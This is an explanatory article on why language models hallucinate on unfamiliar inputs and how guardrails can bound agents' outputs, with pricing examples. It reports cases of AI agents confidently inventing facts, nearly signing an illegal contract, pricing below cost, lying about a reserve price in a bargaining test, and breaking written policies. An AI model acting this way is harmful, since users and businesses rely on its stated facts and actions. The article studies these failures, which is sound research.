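# Hallucination on unfamiliar inputs in language models, and guardrails that bound what they output

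## What counts as an unfamiliar input, a hallucination and a guardrail

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or has no support in the model's sources. Language models hallucinate on many kinds of question, but more often on subjects their training barely covered. A guardrail is a component around a model that blocks, changes or escalates its inputs, outputs or actions. Guardrails matter more now that companies let models set prices and handle bookings, because an invented figure can become a transaction before anyone has read it.

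### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually at random but favouring the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "The new lamp sells for $", a model might assign 20% to "4", 15% to "3" and tiny probabilities to many thousands of others. The probabilities add up to 100%, so the software always has a token to pick, even if the training text never mentioned the lamp. The output will be "I don't know" only if those words are likely too.

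Developers shape the probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on narrower material, such as instructions paired with good answers, or reward it for answers that score well.

An agent is a language model with tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. At each step, the model either replies in text or calls a tool, such as a database lookup or a function that changes a price. The tool's result is then added to the model's input for the next step.

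### Unfamiliar inputs

The standard definition of unfamiliarity in machine learning compares the probability distribution of training examples, P, with the distribution of inputs in use, Q. If Q differs from P, the difference is called distribution shift, and an input that would be very improbable under P is called out-of-distribution. This definition works well for an image classifier with a fixed, known training set. Researchers can train on one domain, test on another and measure the drop in accuracy. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports a substantial drop on a benchmark of real-world shifts.

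For language models, nobody can say clearly what P is. Developers train them on a large part of the web and much other data, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) acknowledges that the line between inside and outside has become blurry. The training data of commercial models are also mostly secret. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that read both images and text, therefore uses open models as a proxy. It finds that its images overlap little with the training data of open models and takes this as evidence about closed models. The inference holds only if the developers of closed models collected similar data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, then adding typing errors to the test stories. These errors are almost certainly unfamiliar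 to the model, but the model is very different from a commercial one.

Even knowing all of the training text would not be enough to tell whether an input is unfamiliar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that the task rule, the tool interface or the safety policy can change while the text looks the same. A model may then seem robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, but still fail under new goals. In practice, it is more useful to ask what is new about an input, and four cases cover most failures.

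The best-studied unfamiliar inputs are those that depend on facts rare in or absent from the training data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) call an input unfamiliar when it looks like the questions in the fine-tuning data but needs concepts beyond what the pretrained model has learned, such as a request for the biography of a little-known person. To measure unfamiliarity on short trivia questions, they show the pretrained model a few worked examples and the question, sample 12 answers, and count the wrong ones. This method has the major advantage of needing no access to the training data, but it defines unfamiliarity through failure, so it cannot distinguish a missing fact from one that was present but hard to recall. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that three popular models, when asked for the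 title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, each produced an answer, but none had the right title or year.

The training text stops at a cutoff date, so it contains nothing about later events. This is a serious problem for prices, since a model may reproduce one that was correct when someone wrote it down but has been wrong for a year.

A task structure that the model has never practised is unfamiliar even when every fact in it is common knowledge. For example, a model may have seen discount arithmetic in many textbooks but never a particular company's pricing tool, with its own field names and units. Unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar facts can also lead to different failures. Kang and colleagues note that models tend to answer questions outside the fine-tuning distribution with nonsense, and questions outside their pretraining knowledge with plausible falsehoods, which are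 harder for a person to spot.

An unfamiliar input can also be a situation that an agent has not met. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, followed by a second phase with newer models. During the second phase, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shopkeeping agent and the agent that acted as its manager were both ready to sign, until another employee mentioned that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. The models may well have seen this law in training, but running a shop in which it mattered was new to them.

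The four cases overlap. For example, a product released last month is both an absent fact and a recent event, and it is also a new situation for an agent that has to stock it.

### Hallucination, error and lying

Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for different things. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any statement that the document did not support, even a true one, and later work extended it to falsehoods about the world. These uses can conflict. Suppose a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. The reply is factually correct but counts as a hallucination under the summarisation definition.

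Liu and colleagues resolve the conflict by making evaluators state three things: a reference world W that fixes what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a policy P for cases where sources disagree. They break an output y, given in reply to an input x, into single claims. The output hallucinates if at least one claim c in it is false:

T(x, c) = false, for some c in y, with truth T judged under W and P.

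In one of their examples, the source article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, but the summary states that the company exceeded them with the same revenue. The summary contains a hallucination even though the figure is right. Their formula leaves out claims whose truth is unknown. For guardrails, it makes sense to count unsupported claims as well, because an agent that makes up a supplier's quote is dangerous even when the quote happens to be accurate.

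Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "hallucination" only for errors stated with confidence, because a wrong answer marked as uncertain at least warns the reader to check. By this definition, "Perhaps $80, but I'm not sure" is not a hallucination, even if it is wrong. Of 91 papers with the word in their titles, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Liu and colleagues also distinguish planning errors from hallucinations. An agent that has the correct cost and still chooses a foolish price has planned badly, but it has no false belief about the world.

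Lying differs from hallucination in another way, because a liar has access to the truth. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) has two models bargain, one as seller and one as buyer. The seller's instructions state the lowest price it may accept, and a seller that lies outright about that price scores 0 on an honesty scale from 0 to 4. If the instructions gave no lowest price and the seller stated one, it would be hallucinating. The buyer would read the same sentence in both cases, so only someone who can inspect the information the seller was given can tell the lie from the hallucination.

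Models also hallucinate on familiar questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues call the equivalent error in models a semantic illusion. They test for it by taking a question the model got wrong and asking it again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, but no new information. If any attempt yields the right answer, they conclude that the model had the knowledge and label the error a semantic illusion. If every attempt is wrong and none expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation, which suggests that the model lacks the knowledge or cannot retrieve it. About ten rewordings are enough for stable labels. The test is lenient, though. For the typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of the rewordings succeeded, depending on the model, and where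 few answers are possible, some of those successes may be luck.

Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna, an agent that runs a store in San Francisco and decides what to sell and at what price. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna told a reporter that the store sold tea, which it does not. Luna chooses the stock, so the subject can hardly have been unfamiliar to it.

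Conversely, a tool can make up for what training lacks. When someone asked the agent in Project Vend to stock Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it searched the web and quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. Where no tool can help, the model should abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or asks for what is missing. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tests this with tasks such as sending an email to an address that the user mentioned only in a phone call. An agent passes if it refuses and says what is missing, and fails if it carries on with a placeholder.

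BeSeenByAI, a company that sells services to make websites more visible to AI systems, tested how readily chatbots abstain about prices. It asked three chatbots, with web search on, for the prices of 136 brands whose sites showed none. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports that 78.5% of the replies contained a price anyway. Some of those prices came from review sites and may have been right, so the figure measures how often chatbots give a price more than how often they hallucinate one. It also comes from a single run by a company with a commercial interest in the subject. Still, the rate for sites that did show a price was 96.7%, only about 18 percentage points higher. Some hallucination seems unavoidable, at least for models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training data, because *Calibrated Language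 Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derives a statistical lower bound on their hallucination rate.

### Where guardrails sit, and what kind they are

An agent's work has five stages: input, generation, output, action and consequence. In a shop, for example, a customer sends a request, the model generates tokens, the finished text proposes a price, software writes that price into the checkout system, and people buy or stay away. A filter can screen the request. During generation, constrained decoding can block tokens that would break a required format. Numeric limits, learned validators and rule engines can check the finished proposal. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) puts its guardrails just before the action. Three checks examine each proposed tool call for faulty arguments, skipped tools and needless calls, and if any check fails, the agent receives a list of the problems and tries again. After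 the consequence, the shop can only apologize and give refunds. The shop's owner cares about the consequence, but every check has to judge an earlier stage.

A limit can be written in the prompt or enforced by code. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) includes a prompt for a customer service agent with the rule that the agent must not guess about a product missing from the database and must escalate the question. The pricing prompt in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) contains the information that no customer would pay more than $4.51, followed by a request to choose a price. Sentences like these are further input to the model, so they make a bad answer less likely but cannot stop the model from returning $45.10. A hard constraint is a condition that code enforces whatever the model outputs.

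Hong and colleagues gave agents written policies for airline bookings, in-car assistance and medical records, and logged every tool call that broke a rule code could have checked. Between 20% and 78% of tasks contained at least one violation. The highest rate came from medical tasks that were designed to provoke violations and gave agents only generic tools. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o broke rules in 52% of runs and GPT-5, a better model, in 20%, though both models are now old. When code enforced the same rules, the rate was necessarily zero, because the code rejected every offending call. Such code prevents only violations of the rules it contains, and it needs correct facts to do so. For example, a check that a ticket belongs to the customer is of little use unless it reads the owner's name from the booking database. A guardrail's trusted state is the set of facts it reads from a database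 or sensor rather than from the model's own text.

Checks can also be inductive or deductive. An inductive check, usually a second language model, has learned from examples what acceptable proposals look like. It can assess vague qualities such as tone, but it will sometimes be wrong. A deductive check applies an explicit rule to facts, and no forbidden action can pass if the rule, the facts and the code are right. Hong and colleagues class a guardrail as inductive if a language model wrote its rules, even when it runs as ordinary code, because the model may have written them wrongly.

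Enforcement by code is different from deduction. A program that blocks every price a judge model scores below 0.5 enforces its threshold without exception, but the score is still a guess. The difference matters for hallucination because Hong and colleagues found no deductive check for some requirements, including the airline policy's ban on information that came from neither the user nor the tools. Code can often stop an agent from acting on invented information, but it generally cannot detect such information in free text.

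### Pricing a product the agent has never seen

An agent might have to set the price of a product unlike anything in its training. The shop's records contain only the unit cost, $50, and the last price, $80. The price that would earn the most is $78, which is not in the records. The $50 comes from the simulated shop in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Akarlar, 2025); the other two figures are illustrative.

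To see what a wrong number costs, suppose that the shop sells 106 minus the price in units each week, and nothing above $106. Weekly profit, leaving overheads aside, is then

(price − 50) × (106 − price) = 784 − (price − 78)².

Up to $106, each week at a wrong price therefore costs the square of its distance from $78.

| Price | Units sold per week | Weekly profit | Shortfall against $78 |
|---|---|---|---|
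| $78 | 28 | $784 | $0 |
| $80 | 26 | $780 | $4 |
| $60 | 46 | $460 | $324 |
| $45 | 61 | −$305 | $1,089 |
| $8 | 98 | −$4,116 | $4,900 |
| $120 | 0 | $0 | $784 |

Keeping the old price costs almost nothing. Mistakenly pricing an $80 item at $8 is ruinous, and the loss grows with each sale. Setting the price too high loses sales, but never costs the shop more than the profit it would have made.

Real and simulated agents have made both mistakes. In the first phase of Project Vend, the agent quoted prices for metal cubes without any research and sold them below cost. Its prices became more realistic after Anthropic showed it the purchase cost of everything in stock and prompted it to research new products before quoting. In Akarlar's simulation, a GPT-4o agent instructed to pursue volume cut prices to around $50 and lost $99,090 in 52 weeks. When instructed to pursue margin, it raised prices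 to $150 and made money, but its customers' trust fell from 0.70 to below 0.5. The wording of the instructions drove the simulated prices, so they illustrate the harm a bad price can do but are little evidence of how often hallucination causes one.

An agent might price an item that costs $50 at $45 for several reasons. If it can see the cost and goes lower to please a customer, it has planned badly. If it reports that the supplier charges $30 when no supplier has quoted a price, it has hallucinated, though $45 may be a sensible price given the invented cost. A check that reads the cost from the database can catch $45 in either case, but it has no similar record to compare with a price of $60.

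## Why pretraining leaves gaps that models fill with guesses

A model trained only on true text would still hallucinate. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this claim for base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned. They show that a calibrated model can avoid errors only if its probabilities separate valid text from errors, and that for some facts the training text gives no basis for separating them. *Nature* published the paper in April 2026, following a September 2025 preprint titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

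### Sorting text and generating it

The argument starts from a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error. For hallucination, an error is a text with at least one falsehood, and "I don't know" counts as valid. The "is it valid?" problem is to sort texts into these two groups. Half of the texts are valid and are sampled in proportion to how often they occur in the source of the training data. The other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. Flipping a coin would sort half of the texts correctly.

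A language model can be used to sort valid texts from errors because it gives every text a probability. A text counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. A birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so a date counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, or about 0.27%.

Theorem 1 connects the mistakes of this sorter to the errors in the model's own output:

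err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the half-and-half mix that the sorter mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts that pass the threshold and how often those same texts occur in the source.

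The proof treats the sorter's two kinds of mistake separately. One is letting an error pass, which happens only when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The errors divide half the mix equally, so each one's share of the mix is half of 1/|E|. Errors that pass are therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the mix.

The other mistake is to reject a valid text. Suppose rejected valid texts make up 10% of the mix, and therefore 20% of the source. If δ is zero, texts below the threshold must also make up 20% of the model's output. Valid texts below the threshold can make up only a small share of the output, at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|. The rest of the 20% must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

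A person's birthday may appear in the source but not in the part of it that the developers collected. A model with no information about the birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold, so the sorter rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up half of the mix. The sorter therefore mislabels half of the mix. No date passes, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

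A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because, if the source always states the date, δ would be 1 for that model. The theorem therefore guarantees errors only when pretraining makes δ small.

There is good reason to expect pretraining to push δ, the gap between the source's and the model's share of texts above the threshold, towards zero. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training texts. If texts above the threshold make up 60% of the source but only 50% of the model's output, developers could lower the loss by slightly raising the probabilities of all those texts and lowering the rest. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this adjustment is exactly δ in size. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has a δ of zero, provided it is flexible enough to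 make the adjustment. There is some evidence for this in practice. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* acknowledges, calibration over a few answer options differs from calibration over freely generated text.

### Facts that appear only once

To get a prediction from Theorem 1, we need to know how often the sorter must fail. Kalai and colleagues calculate this for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. In their simplified setting, the right answer to each question is drawn at random, independently of the others. Training text that omits a person's birthday therefore carries no information about it, so however the sorter labels the dates, it will on average mislabel half of the mix for that person. Doubling that rate, as Theorem 1 does, gives one,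 so a calibrated model that names a date for such a person is almost always wrong.

The overall error rate is then roughly the share of the source that consists of answers missing from the training sample. Statisticians call this share the missing mass. It is impossible to count facts that nobody has collected, but an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, and that I. J. Good published in 1953, gets close:

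missing mass ≈ (examples that appear exactly once) ÷ (all examples)

This works because an example removed at random from the sample is missing from the remaining examples only if it appeared once. The share of examples that appeared once is therefore the chance that a removed example is new relative to all the others, and the next example from the source has almost the same chance of being new.

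Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. This share, 20%, is called the singleton rate. About 20% of birthday statements in the source from which the training text was sampled should then concern people whose birthdays the training text doesn't mention. If questions about people were as frequent as statements about them, a calibrated model that had memorised every statement in the training text would still give a wrong date about 19.9% of the time (20% × 364/365).

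The 2,000 one-off birthdays indicate how much is missing from the training data, but a model need not get them wrong. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a calibrated model that recalls every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses only about the rest.

The exact result, Theorem 3, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

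Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. For 10,000 statements, the term with N is about 0.90, so the formula guarantees nothing. For 100 million statements with the same singleton rate, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% when δ is zero. The Good–Turing estimate needs far less data. With 10,000 statements, it is within about six percentage points of the missing mass, again with 99% confidence.

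Kalai and Vempala had already found a bound of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their model generates text without a prompt and cannot abstain. One of their examples is a post about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes. The newer theorem adds prompts and abstentions, and recovers the old bound as a special case. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that the older result is practical because simple counts over the training data can estimate a calibrated model's hallucination rate. For most commercial models, only the developer could do the counting.

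### Spelling, letter counting and birthdays

The link to classification is useful because researchers have long studied why classifiers fail. Kalai and colleagues use it to separate three cases. One is spelling, which follows patterns that a good model can learn from many examples, so base models rarely misspell words.

Letter counting also follows a rule, but a model may be badly suited to it. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. Models receive text as tokens, here D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. The two models' training data were presumably similar, so the preprint attributes V3's error mainly to the weaker model rather than the data.

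Birthdays have no pattern to learn, so a better model does not help with missing ones. Cleaner data would not help either, since the theorem already assumes error-free training text. More data would turn some one-off facts into repeated ones, but it would also add new one-off facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections that follow a power law, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows.

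Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would only teach a calibrated model to abstain as often as the text does. If 30% of the text's replies about obscure people's dates of birth are "I don't know", the model will abstain 30% of the time and invent a date in nearly all of the other 70%. People write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves. Someone writing an obituary knows the date of birth, so the text gives a confident answer where the model may have no basis for one. Developers can instead write abstentions for the questions that a particular model fails, but this is a form of fine-tuning and deliberately moves the model away from the patterns in the training text.

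Unlike birthdays, country capitals appear so often in training text that their singleton rate (the share of facts that appear exactly once) is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Book and article titles should also have a low rate, because authors and publishers repeat them on web pages, in CVs and in reference lists. But models have been notorious for fabricating titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. The singleton rate is therefore only a lower bound on the error rate, which can be much higher even for facts that the model has seen many times.

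### Testing the prediction

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied the singleton rate, which is the share of records that appeared exactly once. Hallucination increased with this rate, as predicted, going from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%. The smaller rise in hallucination is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose too, but it shows that the singleton rate alone is a poor predictor of how much a model hallucinates.

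Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on 10,000 made-up biographies. In one run, about 28% of the facts appeared once. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times to deliberately worsen the model's calibration. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed level, though it would have kept improving without the repetition. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8% to 10%.

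These results support the theory in small, old models. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal, so it was not a test by sceptics. Repetition, the proposed remedy, makes a model more likely to bring up facts it has learned well when it writes freely. It helps less when a customer asks about one particular product, because the question determines which facts the model needs.

Poor calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) studies a training method that limits how much any single document can influence the model. The method worsened calibration, and hallucination increased. This is consistent with Theorem 1, because a large δ removes the guarantee that errors are common but does not make them rare.

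Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the framework of Kalai and Vempala to prove that almost any model that makes statements outside its training data will hallucinate, even if it gives up calibration. Very few of the unseen statements are true, and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. A model that spreads its probability widely will therefore put most of it on false statements, and one that concentrates it on a few statements will probably pick false ones.

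The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but clearly wrong for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule and apply it to numbers it has never seen together. Das and Srivastava also found that the two rates moved together in an experiment, but they used word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and counted text as "hallucination" if it could not pass for a review. They leave open whether the relationship holds for modern models.

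### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite its title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* warns against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. The preprint's counterexample is a program that answers what it can from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training, the stage after pretraining, could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

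Others have claimed to prove that every model must hallucinate. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses a method called diagonalisation. The proof lists all possible models and questions, then defines the right answer to question 1 as something model 1 does not say, the right answer to question 2 as something neither model 1 nor model 2 says, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on infinitely many questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that hallucination is pervasive.

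That conclusion does not follow, because the proof picks the correct answers specifically so that the models get them wrong, and it doesn't show how often anyone would ask those questions. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but show that even an infinite set of questions can have an arbitrarily small probability of being asked. They prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the chance of a hallucination arbitrarily small. This condition is hard to meet because one-off facts lack enough data. But the result attributes hallucinations to the data and the algorithm, which developers can improve.

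Related theoretical work studies an algorithm that sees more and more valid sentences of an unknown language and must produce new valid ones. Earlier results often required errors to stop eventually. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi and Wei (2026) allow infinitely many errors at a limited rate, and prove that tolerating a higher rate makes more collections of languages learnable. The rate seems the right thing to study, because a shop can tolerate one invented price in a million but not one in five.

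Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that hallucination is built into the transformer. They say that it has to produce some next token and that its probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than knowledge, so it has no basis for deciding when to abstain. In their view, better incentives can change the style of the output but not the cause of hallucination, and only an external check on the truth can eliminate hallucination.

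Their claim about abstention is too strong. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 4,326 short factual questions. By default, it declined 63% of them, and about 43% of its answers were right. When instructed to guess, it answered nearly everything. The share of questions it answered correctly rose by 6 percentage points and the share it got wrong rose by 56, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. The model had evidently been declining mostly questions it would have got wrong, which requires some internal signal of what it knows.

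The signal is imperfect, however. Even when free to abstain, the model answered 21% of the questions incorrectly. Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that an external check can stop errors the model would let through, at least where the check has the facts. Their system, a model whose claims must pass a check against a store of verified facts, is quite similar to the database program in the preprint. Both sides agree that a system need not hallucinate if it abstains whenever it lacks a verified answer, and the remaining dispute is whether training can make a model do this without an external check.

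A more modest criticism is that Kalai and colleagues do not empirically separate the two causes they propose, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes. They hold that models hallucinate partly because they lack facts and partly because common tests reward guessing, and they propose changes to how tests are scored. The singleton result applies to missing facts in base models, and it cannot show how much of a finished chatbot's hallucination comes from either cause.

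### What unfamiliar inputs add

None of these results depends on a distribution shift between training and use. Kalai and colleagues assume users' questions come from the same distribution as the training text, and the model still errs because any finite sample leaves some facts out.

Distribution shift makes wrong answers more common. Users may ask about rare things more often than the training text mentions them. In the birthday example, the 20% rate applies only if questions follow the frequencies in the source. If half of all questions concern people the sample missed, a model that never abstains will get about half of its answers wrong. Every question about a product released after the training cutoff concerns a missing fact.

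Distribution shift can also produce errors where no fact is missing. The preprint's example is the question of which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead, which some models may get wrong because of its unusual form. A prompt can even rule out a true continuation. Kalai and Vempala imagine a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", after which an admission of ignorance is improbable. Both papers say to expect higher error rates under shift, but neither gives a formula for the increase. δ describes the model on the training distribution, so a small value there may not hold on another distribution.

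Another limitation of the theory is that its theorems count every inexact number as an error, however close it is. Unlike birthdays, prices follow patterns, so a model can estimate the price of a new lamp from the prices of similar lamps. Its estimate will often be close but seldom exact. In the shop described earlier, where the best price was $78, prices of $79 and $8 would both count as errors, although the first would cost the shop $1 a week and the second $4,900.

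## How fine-tuning and scoring shape the answer to an unknown question

Pretraining leaves a model without some facts. When a question depends on one of them, fine-tuning largely determines whether the model invents an answer, gives a vaguer one or abstains. Developers influence this through the example answers they use in training and the points they award for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know".

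### Learning a blind guess

Kang and colleagues propose that a model learns how to respond to unfamiliar questions from the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If an example concerns something the pretrained model knows, fine-tuning only has to strengthen an existing link between question and answer. Without such a link, the model would have to memorise the answer, which is slow. It can reduce its training loss faster by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions have in common.

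They call the result a "blind guess". Formally, it is the single distribution of answers that minimizes total loss over all the unfamiliar examples, regardless of the question. When developers fine-tune on target answers, the blind guess is the mix of target answers in those examples. Suppose the unfamiliar examples in a shop's fine-tuning data are obscure lamps, all priced between $20 and $60. The hypothesis predicts that the model will quote a price in this range for any lamp it does not know, even one that sells for $300.

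Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, using multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right option a probability below about 70%. They fine-tuned two versions of the model, one with unfamiliar questions whose answers were spread evenly over the four letters, and the other with unfamiliar questions whose answers were half B and half C. Both versions favoured the right option on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first version's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C. The two versions' training differed only in the unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have caused the difference in their answers.

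The same method can teach abstention. A model fine-tuned on the true answer to every trivia question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly abstained instead. As a control, they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, and that model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. Developers therefore need to find out which questions their model cannot answer, because abstentions added at random mostly teach it to abstain on questions it can answer. The published version of the paper reports the same pattern in trivia experiments with another small model, Mistral 7B.

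Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own answers instead of supplying target answers, and the reward determines how the model responds when it doesn't know the answer. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. With four options, a random guess earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. When the model also lost 3 points for abstaining, guessing was the better choice, and it guessed on unfamiliar questions. It abstained on them when there was no penalty for doing so.

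### Reward models hallucinate too

If a model can write only half of a biography accurately, answering "I don't know" leaves out that half too. Developers can instead reward each true statement and penalise each false one. Checking every statement during training is slow and expensive, so they often train a reward model to predict the score an answer deserves.

A reward model also guesses when it scores unfamiliar statements. When the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data were all true, it learned to rate unfamiliar statements as true, including false ones. Kang and colleagues argue that such overestimates do more harm than underestimates, because training then rewards the language model for inventing things. They propose a "conservative reward model", which is trained on text generated by the same pretrained model it was built from. This text tends to be wrong where the pretrained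 model lacks knowledge, so most unfamiliar examples receive low scores, and the reward model learns to give unfamiliar statements low scores.

The conservative reward model was compared with a standard one trained on text from GPT-3.5. In biographies, 47% of the statements were true after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% after further training with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. For summaries of film and book plots, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the conservative reward model led to at least as many true statements and far fewer false ones, so the improvement did not come only from writing less. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model with only ordinary fine-tuning described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with conservative rewards wrote only that it was a series of short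 films featuring puppets, though it was still wrong to call the show a series of films.

In this experiment, the same automated fact-checker labelled the reward models' training data and judged the final text, so some of the improvement may reflect what that tool accepts. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account best describes entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar.

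### New facts in the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples can also make a model fail on questions it could previously answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model now long out of date. They asked the pretrained model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if every attempt failed. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized question sets with different shares of unknown facts.

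The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and accuracy was lower the more unknown facts the set contained. A simple formula fitted the results well:

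accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples that it has learned. Accuracy fell by up to 14 percentage points, and by up to 6 points on seven kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data. Learning new facts about the locations of places worsened answers about who founded a company, which suggests that the model had picked up a general tendency to answer without a basis. In the worst case, Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on unknown facts until it had memorised them. Accuracy on questions that the pretrained model had reliably answered was then 56%, compared with 96% when they stopped early.

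They count every such failure as a hallucination, although the model may have forgotten some of the facts. Kang's blind guess may explain the early part of training, when the model has not yet memorised the unknown answers and can only learn what they look like. The advice to match fine-tuning examples to what a model already knows has had some influence. Gekhman and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 followed it.

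Later work makes it doubtful that new facts are harmful in themselves. In the fine-tuning experiments by Miao and Kearns described earlier, every fact was new, yet repeating some examples at the right time reduced hallucination. All these experiments used small or old models, so they show how fine-tuning can cause hallucination but provide little evidence of how much remains in current models.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

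Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. For example, a model that guesses a random date for someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a model that answers "I don't know" has no chance.

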